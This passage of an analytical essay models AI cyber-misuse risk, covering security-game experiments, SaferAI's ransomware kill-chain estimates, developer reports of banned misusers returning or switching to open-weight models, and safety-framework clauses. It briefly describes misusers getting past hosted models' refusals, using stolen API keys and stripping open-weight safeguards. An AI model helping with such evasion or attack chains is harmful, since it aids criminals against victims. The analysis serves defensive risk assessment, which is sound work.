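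Even with this correction, the refitted defences did badly at first. In the second round on one layout of animals, the defence based on the corrected weights lost 5.26 points per player, while repeating the worst-case patrol from the first round lost 0.18. Kar and colleagues explain that in the opening round they had seen how players behaved at only a few levels of protection, and the new patrols used others. More data from the same patrols would not have helped. On another layout, the same model took all five rounds to make up its early losses, and two more elaborate models never did. A further model, which adjusted for players' past successes and failures and gave less weight to the early data, lost only 0.10 in the second round on the first layout and did better than the others throughout. Defences for AI systems that hold against a fixed set of tests have likewise done much worse against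 testers who adapt.

An extended version of the study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), repeated the game with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia and reports that the adaptive model again performed best.

### Small stakes and volunteers

In Yang's game each point was worth one cent. Players earned about $1.95 for 28 minutes, and a poor choice cost them a few cents. People who face prison or who have spent months on a plan presumably think harder, which would push λ up. Some evidence suggests that the size of the payment matters less than one would expect. *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a 2017 review, reports that people play a wide range of economic games very similarly on Mechanical Turk and in the laboratory, where the stakes are usually about ten times higher. But even the laboratory stakes are small, and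 the comparison does not cover games in which losing is a disaster.

The experiments also screened out careless players. Nguyen and colleagues gave the online workers two extra games with an obviously best gate and discarded anyone who missed it, and Kar and colleagues dropped players who got a practice game wrong. This is good experimental practice, but it probably makes λ higher than it would be for everyone who signed up. Many people who try to misuse an AI model would fail such a test.

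The players also had better information than most misusers. They saw the exact reward, penalty and guard probability for every target, whereas a misuser has to guess how often an open-weight model will give a correct answer. On the other hand, some apparent preferences may come from the game's layout, since players' choices also depended on things such as a target's position on the screen. More recent work on computer security does not fill the gap. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) recruited 83 online workers from software and IT services, 80 of whom finished, but they played the defender against an automated attacker.

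Two features of the games probably exaggerate switching. Choosing a different gate took one click, while a misuser who leaves a hosted model may need new hardware and new skills. The gate game also required everyone to open a gate, so it cannot measure how many people would give up, and the displaced share depends on that number. An analyst can add giving up as a fourth option in the quantal response model. If giving up appeals to misusers exactly as much as route B does today, the shares among people who make an attempt stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a record of attempts would look the same. But blocking A cuts the risk by 54 per cent instead of 39, because many of the people who leave route A stop trying.

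## Expert estimates in AI cyber-misuse risk models

In the gate experiments, the researchers could set the guards and count how players responded. Nobody can do that with criminals who use AI, so people who model AI misuse mostly ask experts for estimates, as the Department of Homeland Security did for its event trees. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made one of the first detailed attempts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI adds to the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyber attack, ranging from an amateur's fake invoices to a state's theft of missile designs. They hope security teams will use such results to decide which defences to prioritise.

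### Four factors and a chain of steps

Murray and colleagues describe each kind of attack by who carries it out, whom it hits and how. Two of the nine models cover ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One of these concerns smaller firms and the other larger ones. Other models cover data theft with bought passwords and the sabotage of electricity networks. In every model, the expected damage per year is

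number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attempt succeeds only if every step in a chain succeeds. The steps come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which the MITRE organisation sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or sending stolen data out of it. A tactic goes into the chain only if failing at it would end the attack. The chance of success is

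P(success) = ∏ P(step i succeeds | step i − 1 succeeded, AI's test score),

where the test measures hacking ability. Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees, which can include alternative steps, but decided against them. A tree would have to describe one particular network, for which data are scarce, and experts might have to estimate an impossible number of probabilities.

They first estimated a baseline, the damage attackers would do without useful help from AI. For ransomware against smaller firms, they started with about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers and carry out the attacks. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of around ten skilled people, and that 80 of those groups attack firms of the right size. Of the 80, they estimated that 32 both lock the victim's files and steal copies, and that about 10 of the 32 get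 in by exploiting a flaw in software exposed to the internet. Each of these groups makes about 200 attempts a year.

The chain for this attack has nine steps that can fail:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064.

In order, these are the chances of getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, exploring the network, moving to other machines, collecting data, controlling the attack from outside, sending the data out, and encrypting the files. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The baseline damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

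### Human and simulated experts

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, which contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate each factor in the model if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time.

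This work covered only the model of ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asking it to estimate as each would. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's range, and multiplied the values together. Many runs give a distribution of yearly damage. Because each run uses a single expert's numbers, if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, that pessimism carries through to the damage estimate. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' estimates with 2025 AI range from about $9 million a year at the 5th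 percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th.

The researchers also had the simulated experts make estimates for the human experts' ransomware model. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average. For the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by as much as 70 per cent, and their estimates of the total increase could be less than a tenth of the human ones. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about these quantities than about the probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be only because a probability cannot exceed 1. But the numbers of attackers and attempts also depend on what criminals decide to do, which was the hardest judgement in the terrorism models too. One argument in the workshop was that groups might not want to attack more often even if AI let them,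 because more attacks would attract attention. The experts found this hard to quantify.

### Where the models put the increase

In seven of the nine models, the expected damage is higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase is for phishing by the amateur. If an AI could solve every task in both tests, the estimates would be much higher still.

AI lowers the estimate in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The second reason comes from the statistics. For quantities, the fitted distribution has a mean of

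(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose that the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, but could be anything from 1 to 40. The mean is 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks that AI raises the most likely number to 11, and gives a range of 8 to 14, produces a mean of 11. The estimated risk then falls even though the expert thought AI would help the attackers.

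The researchers used Shapley values, the same order-averaged scores as in the pairs of safeguards, to divide the increase among the factors. Here they applied them to the logarithm of the damage. If Bᵢ is the baseline mean of factor i and Uᵢ is its mean with AI, changing that factor always adds log Uᵢ − log Bᵢ, whichever factors have changed before it. The average over all the orders is therefore

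φᵢ = log(Uᵢ / Bᵢ).

Each published share is φᵢ divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the φᵢ. None of the four main factors leads in every model, and attempts per attacker does not lead in any. According to the summary, the steps that gain most from AI are initial access (getting in), execution (running malicious code) and impact (the final damage, such as encrypting files). The detailed results also include gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. The pattern varies so much between models that the share for initial access is negative in some.

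### Why the shares do not rank safeguards

The following table applies the formula to ransomware against smaller firms, using the baseline and the simulated experts' most likely values for 2025 AI. The published shares use means, so they will differ somewhat. The second-to-last column shows how much the chance of a successful attack would fall if AI stopped helping with that step, and the last column shows how much it would fall if a defender halved the step's chance of success.

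| Step | Baseline | With AI | Share of the increase | Fall without AI's help | Fall from halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.66 | 20% | 9% | 50% |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.61 | 41% | 18% | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 17% | 8% | 50% |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 0.70 | 16% | 7% | 50% |
| Impact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 6% | 3% | 50% |

Each step's share of the increase does not show which step a security team should defend first. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so halving the chance at impact, which has the smallest share, reduces it as much as halving the chance at execution, which has the largest. The steps all belong to one minimal cut set, so they have the same Fussell-Vesely value. To set priorities, a firm needs to know what it would cost to cut each step's chance of success by a given fraction.

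The shares are useful for the narrower question of how much damage an AI model adds at each step, which might help its developer decide which requests to refuse. Refusing to help with execution would remove about six times as much of that damage as refusing to help with impact. Even this estimate assumes that attackers who lose the model's help go back to working as they did before AI, and do not try another model.

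The formula for φᵢ is also simple because there is only one path. In the earlier example, a safeguard's contribution depended on the order in which safeguards were added, because blocking route B had no effect until route A was closed. In a chain of necessary steps, no step can replace another, so each safeguard contributes the same amount in any order, and averaging over the orders doesn't change the result.

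### A second way into the network

Murray and colleagues say they leave out "multiple possible attack paths". In their ransomware model, attackers can get in only by exploiting a software flaw. The survey they cite attributes 29 per cent of ransomware incidents at firms of 100 to 250 employees to software flaws, and 30 per cent to compromised passwords and other credentials. To allow for this, they multiplied the 32 suitable groups by 0.29 and rounded up to 10. The model therefore holds the share of attackers on one route constant, like the 70 per cent on route A in the three-route example. If every firm fixed its flaws, the estimated damage would fall from $102 million to nothing, but in reality the ten groups could switch to the routes the other 22 already use.

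Suppose that a group can also get in with a stolen password, that this works with a made-up probability of 0.40, and that the rest of the chain is unchanged. Murray and colleagues define two rules for alternatives within a step, although they use neither for initial access here. Under CHOICE, the attacker can attempt only one alternative. Under OR, the attacker can attempt all of them, and the step succeeds if any one works. An attacker who can try both methods gets in with probability 1 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.76. The table gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

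| Defence | Flaws only | Picks the better way (CHOICE) | Tries both ways (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Halve the success of exploiting flaws | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Block flaws completely | 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Halve the success of execution | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

If flaws are the only way in, blocking them removes all the risk. If passwords also offer a way in, blocking flaws removes a third of the risk from a group that picks the better way and 47 per cent from a group that tries both. Halving the chance that execution succeeds removes half the risk in every case, so it ranks above blocking flaws when there are two ways in. This ranking depends on the made-up figure for how often passwords work, which must be above 30 per cent for a group that picks one way in, or above 37.5 per cent for a group that tries both.

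The new path may also differ at later steps. A stolen administrator password might make it easier to run malicious code without setting off alarms. If it raised the chance of execution from 0.50 to 0.75, the first two steps would succeed with probability 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, the same as with a software flaw. Blocking flaws would then not lower the chance that a group able to use either path completes those two steps. An OR or CHOICE rule inside one step cannot represent this, because the model multiplies by the same later probabilities whichever way the attacker got in.

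The experts' estimates already account for some switching between techniques. When Murray and colleagues set the baseline for execution, they allowed that an attacker whose first technique fails might try another. The human experts noted that there could be several ways to move between machines, which made it hard to give one average. Halving a step's probability in these models therefore means halving the attacker's overall chance of success at that step, whatever techniques they try. A product that stops one technique will usually reduce that chance by less than half.

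### Attackers who use the time they save

Murray and colleagues' own estimate of attempts per year suggests another kind of adaptation. They worked out how much labour an attack takes. Half of all attempts fail after about one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, for an average of

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days.

Suppose a new safeguard at the first step halves the number of attempts that get past the early stage. Three quarters of attempts now fail after a day, and the average time per attempt falls to 2.6 days. A group with the same amount of labour could make about 1.6 times as many attempts, so its successes would fall by only 19 per cent. A safeguard that halved success at the end of the chain would save the group no time, so successes would fall by 50 per cent. If the number of attempts were fixed, either safeguard would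 halve successes.

Whether groups would redeploy the time is uncertain. Murray and colleagues doubted that ten people could manage as many attacks at once as their labour would allow, but they found no shortage of vulnerable firms. One of their checks on the figure of 200 attempts assumed that a group needs about twelve ransoms a year to keep going. If 10 per cent of attempts succeed technically and 30 per cent of those victims pay, that takes 400 attempts. By the same reasoning, a group whose chance of technical success halved would need 800. The published model keeps the number of attempts at 200 whatever defenders do.

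### Extending and updating the models

Murray and colleagues leave defenders' reactions out of their first models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster, and they say these reactions would be easy to add. The arithmetic would be easy, but getting the estimates would be harder. Each expert has already given 50 estimates for one model, which took busy specialists weeks or months, and asking for all of them again with a single new defence in place would double that work. Simulated experts would take much less time. However, their estimates were lowest relative to humans' for the quantities that depend on attackers' decisions, so those estimates would most need checking.

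Murray and colleagues also say that modellers must keep adapting and replacing their models as crime changes. They give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to lock files and steal data but now increasingly only steals data. The ransomware model treats encryption as a necessary step, so it would leave out a group that stopped encrypting but still extorted money. Law enforcement may also have moved people between groups. Police disrupted LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, in February 2024, and the number of ransomware groups listing victims then rose from 43 to 68, according to figures Murray and colleagues collected. The rise is consistent with some of LockBit's affiliates having started new groups, but it does not show that they did. Updating the model would eventually correct its totals, but too late to help a firm choosing a safeguard now.

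The last reply is that nobody should yet use the exact numbers to make decisions. Murray and colleagues think the results can still help with "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization". This seems reasonable for comparing kinds of attack, since an error that affects every model equally will cancel out. For comparing safeguards, however, the rankings may be less reliable than the exact numbers, because misusers switching methods in response to a safeguard changes the ranking without affecting the estimate of today's risk.

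The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, makes the stronger claim that risk models can guide safeguards by revealing bottlenecks. If one AI capability opens up one or more whole paths, developers can concentrate on it. This is sound when the modeller has checked that no other path avoids that capability. Modelling a single chain can't show this, because every step in it looks like a bottleneck. The paper contrasts its approach with that of Rodriguez and colleagues, who count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources, and then measure how much AI reduces its cost. SaferAI prefers probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk, but costs may be more useful for predicting where attackers go next. In Böhme and Moore's model, for instance, the attacker moves to the cheapest threat left open.

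### Safeguards on the AI itself

None of the nine risk models includes the safeguards that an AI developer controls. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, either by getting past a hosted model's refusals or by modifying an open-weight model. They suggest that a later version could include a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left it out because determined attackers can still get past the safeguards of even the best models.

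If modellers add a factor for the chance that attackers get access to AI, they should apply it only to the increase in damage due to AI. Suppose damage is 100 without AI and 160 with it, and half of the attackers get access. Multiplying all 160 by 0.5 would give 80, less than the damage without AI. The right figure is 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 130. The chance of access also has to cover every suitable AI model. If a developer blocks half of the attackers who now have access, and those attackers all switch to an equally good open-weight model, the figure stays at 130.

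Safety cases come closer to representing what misusers do when a safeguard slows them down. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a developer estimates two curves, one for a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work and one for how long novices will keep trying. Paid testers try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and the developer uses the time they need to adjust the first curve. Comparing the two curves gives the risk with safeguards, from which the developer subtracts the risk if the assistant had never been released. Because people who would have to work too long give up, this model can include the deterrence that a fixed-probability tree leaves out.

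The subtraction can also account for the next-best route, if the developer carefully considers what else novices could use. In an invented example, causing the harm takes six months without AI, two with an unprotected assistant and five with a safeguarded one. Eight per cent of novices would work for as long as six months, 12 per cent for five, 30 per cent for three and 40 per cent for two, and everyone who finishes succeeds. The safeguards then cut the share who succeed from 40 to 12 per cent. But if novices could cause the harm in three months with another company's model, they would switch to it, and 30 per cent would succeed. The safeguards would then lower the share by 10 percentage points instead of 28.

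The safety case would look better if the other model were available. Without that model, the assistant with its safeguards adds 4 percentage points to the 8 per cent who would succeed anyway. With it, the assistant adds nothing to the 30 per cent who would succeed anyway. A developer could therefore truthfully argue that its assistant adds no risk, even though its safeguards do little to reduce the total. The example safety case aims only to show that the assistant's contribution stays below a threshold. It covers a single pathway to harm and assumes that the assistant cannot help with others.

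### Networks that update on evidence

Newer work replaces the fixed chain with a more flexible Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting the probabilities in such a network from test results, historical data and expert estimates, with each estimate weighted by the expert's confidence. A computer recalculates every probability in the network when new evidence arrives, such as a jump in AI ability. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but each step depends only on the one before it and on the AI's test score. Murray and colleagues say their version cannot answer general questions, such as how likely one tactic is to succeed given that another has.

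A network can represent switching with an arrow from the defence to the misuser's choice of route. For the three-route example, this reproduces the displaced-share formula, but the value of d still has to come from an expert or a record. SaferAI's nine experts estimated how each factor would change as AI improved, not what attackers would do if a defender closed a route.

Updating on observed data may not give the right d either. Developers tend to strengthen safeguards when misuse is rising, so the data might show strong safeguards alongside many attempts, making the safeguards look useless. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, compares SaferAI's approach with the Bayesian-network one and mentions Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effect of deliberate interventions. These rules separate what a strong safeguard causes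 from what usually accompanies it, but they need a correct diagram. The paper also says that current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables in AI risk, and are even further from adjusting their own probabilities as circumstances change.

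## Observed misuse of AI systems and the next available model

An analyst can estimate the displaced share for AI misuse by asking experts to guess it or by looking at what misusers did after a developer stopped them. Developers see some of this because they investigate suspicious accounts and ban those that break their rules, and they publish some of the cases.

### Banned users who came back

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study. Both figures cover only people whom a developer stopped, and neither includes how many of them returned or went elsewhere, so the evidence on that comes from individual cases.

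Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines in support of a political party. Anthropic banned the accounts, but expects the people responsible to open new ones and has built detection around their habits. In Kenya, one user was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the opinions of ordinary citizens. Anthropic found this user after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service. It is unclear from the tip whether the Kenyan operator came to Claude because of OpenAI's ban or had used both companies' models from the start.

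A ban removes a person from the route but, unlike the hardening in the three-route example, leaves the route as easy as before. Suppose a share r of the banned users return to the hosted model and succeed as often as they used to, and the rest give up. Banning everyone on route A is then worth 0.21 × (1 − r), or 0.105 if half return.

Some misusers use stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to call a hosted model, instead of opening their own accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties in the spring of 2026 ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, moved their work onto victims' keys when they found them, and used one key for about three weeks. Stricter checks on new accounts would push more people towards stolen keys, but better refusals would not, since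 a stolen key gives access to the same model.

Misusers may also move between one developer's models. Except for one case of illicit distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), all the misuse that Anthropic describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This pattern could have arisen because misusers chose the models that were easiest to misuse, because they had no access to the newer Fable and Mythos, or because they used those models without Anthropic noticing.

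### Several models at once

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use more than one AI model. One was a covert influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that one group it had disrupted was one Anthropic had recently reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used several models at different stages.

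These cases show that some misusers already have a second model at hand, but not that anyone switched because a developer had hardened the first. In most of them, the users gave each model a different job. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, probably sent image prompts to other systems because Claude does not make images. If an operation needs both models, they belong under an AND-gate, and blocking either one stops the operation. If the second model could do the first one's job, they belong under an OR-gate, and a user who has already set up both loses very little when one is blocked. A military researcher in China ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude and connected that model to the targeting software Claude was helping to write. Nobody outside the project can tell how much of Claude's work the local model could have taken over.

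In the clearest case of a ban coming too late, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform runs on local models on the service's own premises, so when Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost an engineering assistant but the platform was unaffected. The operation needed a hosted model only while the consultant was building the platform, so the value of blocking access to one depended on when Anthropic did it.

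Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions a finding by researchers at Dream that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This alone does not show that the model was open, because an agent is a program that directs a model through a series of steps, and the program can be open while the model is not. For example, some of the groups that Anthropic banned were running publicly available attack agents with Claude.

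### What a developer cannot see

When a banned user's activity stops, the developer's records look the same whether that person gave up, opened an account with a rival or downloaded an open-weight model. The last possibility is the hardest to check because, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, anyone can run copies of such a model on private systems that can't be monitored.

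Developers could learn more by comparing records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over Kenya, but the gain would be modest. Suppose a developer bans 100 misusers and its rivals recognise ten of them among their new users. The displaced share is then at least 0.10, but it could be as high as 1, because the other 90 may all be using open-weight models. If the people who move succeed as often as on route B, blocking route A in the three-route example is worth between 0.07 and 0.20. Without the comparison, the range would be 0.07 to 0.21.

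The published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel activity it has found, not as typical misuse. The users behind them are probably more persistent than the average misuser, so the cases may exaggerate how often people return. But misusers who left for open-weight models are missing from the records. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

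Developers see little of what happens after a model produces its output. Anthropic loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live, and relies on public research and data from other platforms to learn what happened next. Surveys asking misusers which model they turned to may also give wrong answers, because some misusers may not know which model they are using. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, while stealing the customers' credentials.

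### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can directly observe misusers switching to open-weight models, so the best alternative is to measure how much a misuser would lose by switching. Under the gap rule, blocking the best route is worth only that route's lead over the next one. Two organisations have estimated this lead in months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months under this lenient test, and would be six months if the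 open model's score had to be strictly higher. A similar calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 gave a lag of three months.

The lead looks larger when measured in ability. The average gap was 8 points on the index (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and developers of closed models do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that factor applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But people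 who run private benchmarks often use open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals and so exaggerate the gap.

AISI tested hacking ability in July 2026 by giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest were ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest were for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The results also do not show whether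 a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. The networks have no active defenders, so they are easier targets than a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, and has probably underestimated them slightly.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer estimates, both from the autumn of 2026.

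| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

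Open models' lag behind closed models in hacking had been narrowing. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had put it at 6 to 10 months. But AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight, performed significantly below the most recent closed models. Epoch AI's October figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is consistent with a lag that has stopped shrinking, although a different set of tests could also explain the change.

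Z.ai's own test results for GLM-5.3 are more favourable. Axios reported in August that the model scored 84.5 per cent on a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but trailed them on a benchmark for developing attacks. A developer that chooses which tests to publish can hide a lag of months.

The lag in months also leaves out price. At advertised prices, a full run through AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with a closed model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network, but an attacker with many targets and little money might choose it even if no developer had hardened anything, as Böhme and Moore's cost-minded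 attacker would.

A hosted model's lead also does not matter for a task that the open model can already do. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet sent to users. Refusals by a stronger hosted model would do little to prevent such attacks.

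### What a lead of a few months is worth

After stealing data from hotel-booking and financial companies, one group of criminals attacked about thirty AI firms in four days. Their stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

An invented example converts the lag into harm. Suppose that misusers make ten attempts a month and always take the best route. Attempts through a new hosted model succeed with probability 0.30, and attempts through the best open-weight model with probability 0.20, so the lead is 0.10. If the open-weight model closes that lead steadily over L months, the average lead is 0.05, and blocking the hosted model averts

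10 × L × 0.05

successes. That is 2 over four months and 3.5 over seven. A fixed-probability tree would credit the block with all the successes that misusers would otherwise have had through the hosted model.

| Lag | Successes averted, fixed probabilities | Lead closes steadily | Lead closes in one step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 months | 21 | 3.5 | 7 |

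The last column may be more realistic, because open-weight models improve only when somebody releases a new one. Even so, the fixed-probability figure is three times too high.

In both columns, misusers act as soon as they can. A patient misuser could instead wait for the open-weight model to catch up and then succeed with probability 0.30, so the block would only postpone the harm. AISI values the lead mainly for this delay, which it calls preparation time, because defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have equally strong ones without safeguards. If defenders use the four months to fix enough weaknesses to halve the chance of success on every route, they avert 1.5 successes a month from then on. Within two months, they have averted more than the block did while the lead was closing. If they do nothing with the time, the block has only the benefit shown in the table.

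The example also assumes that the hosted model does not change. If the developer keeps releasing better models, it renews its lead each time, and blocking misuse of each new model continues to prevent up to one success a month. But the open-weight model also improves, so the total risk can rise even if every hosted model is perfectly protected.

### Safety frameworks and other developers' models

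Some developers' safety frameworks let the safeguards required for a dangerous model depend on what rivals have released. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with the same dangerous capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it used the provision, Anthropic committed to acknowledging the total risk and pressing the US government for regulation.

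OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It deliberately raised the models' biological capabilities, tested them, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near their level. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do.

The gap rule supports such clauses, because safeguards on a hosted model achieve nothing against a misuser who would do as well with an open-weight one. The safeguards still cost money and turn away some legitimate users, such as security staff testing their own systems. A developer might do more good by spending the money on safeguards at a step that every route needs. The clauses also require a developer to consider what misusers would do next, which a fixed-probability tree does not.

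The main objection is that a clause that is reasonable for one developer can be harmful when every developer has it. Suppose two companies each host a model that gives a misuser a 0.30 chance of success, and the best open-weight model gives a 0.20 chance.

| Who blocks misuse | Misuser's best chance |
|---|---|
| Neither company | 0.30 |
| Either one alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Each company can correctly say that its own safeguards would achieve nothing while the other's model is available. If both act on this, neither adds safeguards, although together they could have cut the risk by a third. Suppose that each cares about the total risk, and that adding safeguards is as bad for each as a 0.04 increase in that risk. Each should then add safeguards if it expects the other to, because doing so would cut the risk by 0.10, but not otherwise. Each needs only credible assurance that the other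 will act, which a published commitment or an outside inspector could provide. A company that cares mostly about losing customers to a less strict rival would need more than an assurance.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards only if they stay stronger than the other developer's. If every developer had the same clause, none could use it to drop below the least protective developer. But all the others could come down almost to that level, and misusers could then choose among nearly unprotected models.

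The reasoning behind the gpt-oss release has a related weakness, because small increases from successive releases can add up. If every new open-weight model raises the chance of success by 0.01 over the best model already available, no single developer adds much, but ten releases raise the chance from 0.20 to 0.30 and remove the lead in the example.

The case for relaxing safeguards also depends on whether the rival model is hosted or open-weight. A company that hosts its model can strengthen its safeguards later, so a developer that relaxes its own in response is reacting to a weakness that may not last. AISI notes that once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse. The clauses are therefore easier to justify when the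 rival is an open-weight model that is already public and equally capable. On AISI's figures for hacking, most hosted models would face such a rival within about seven months of release.

Even then, removing the safeguards would have downsides that the gap rule leaves out. Some misusers will not bother to set up an open-weight model, and they would return to a developer that stopped enforcing its rules. The developer would also give up the investigations that produce threat reports, which are almost the only direct evidence of what misusers do with AI.

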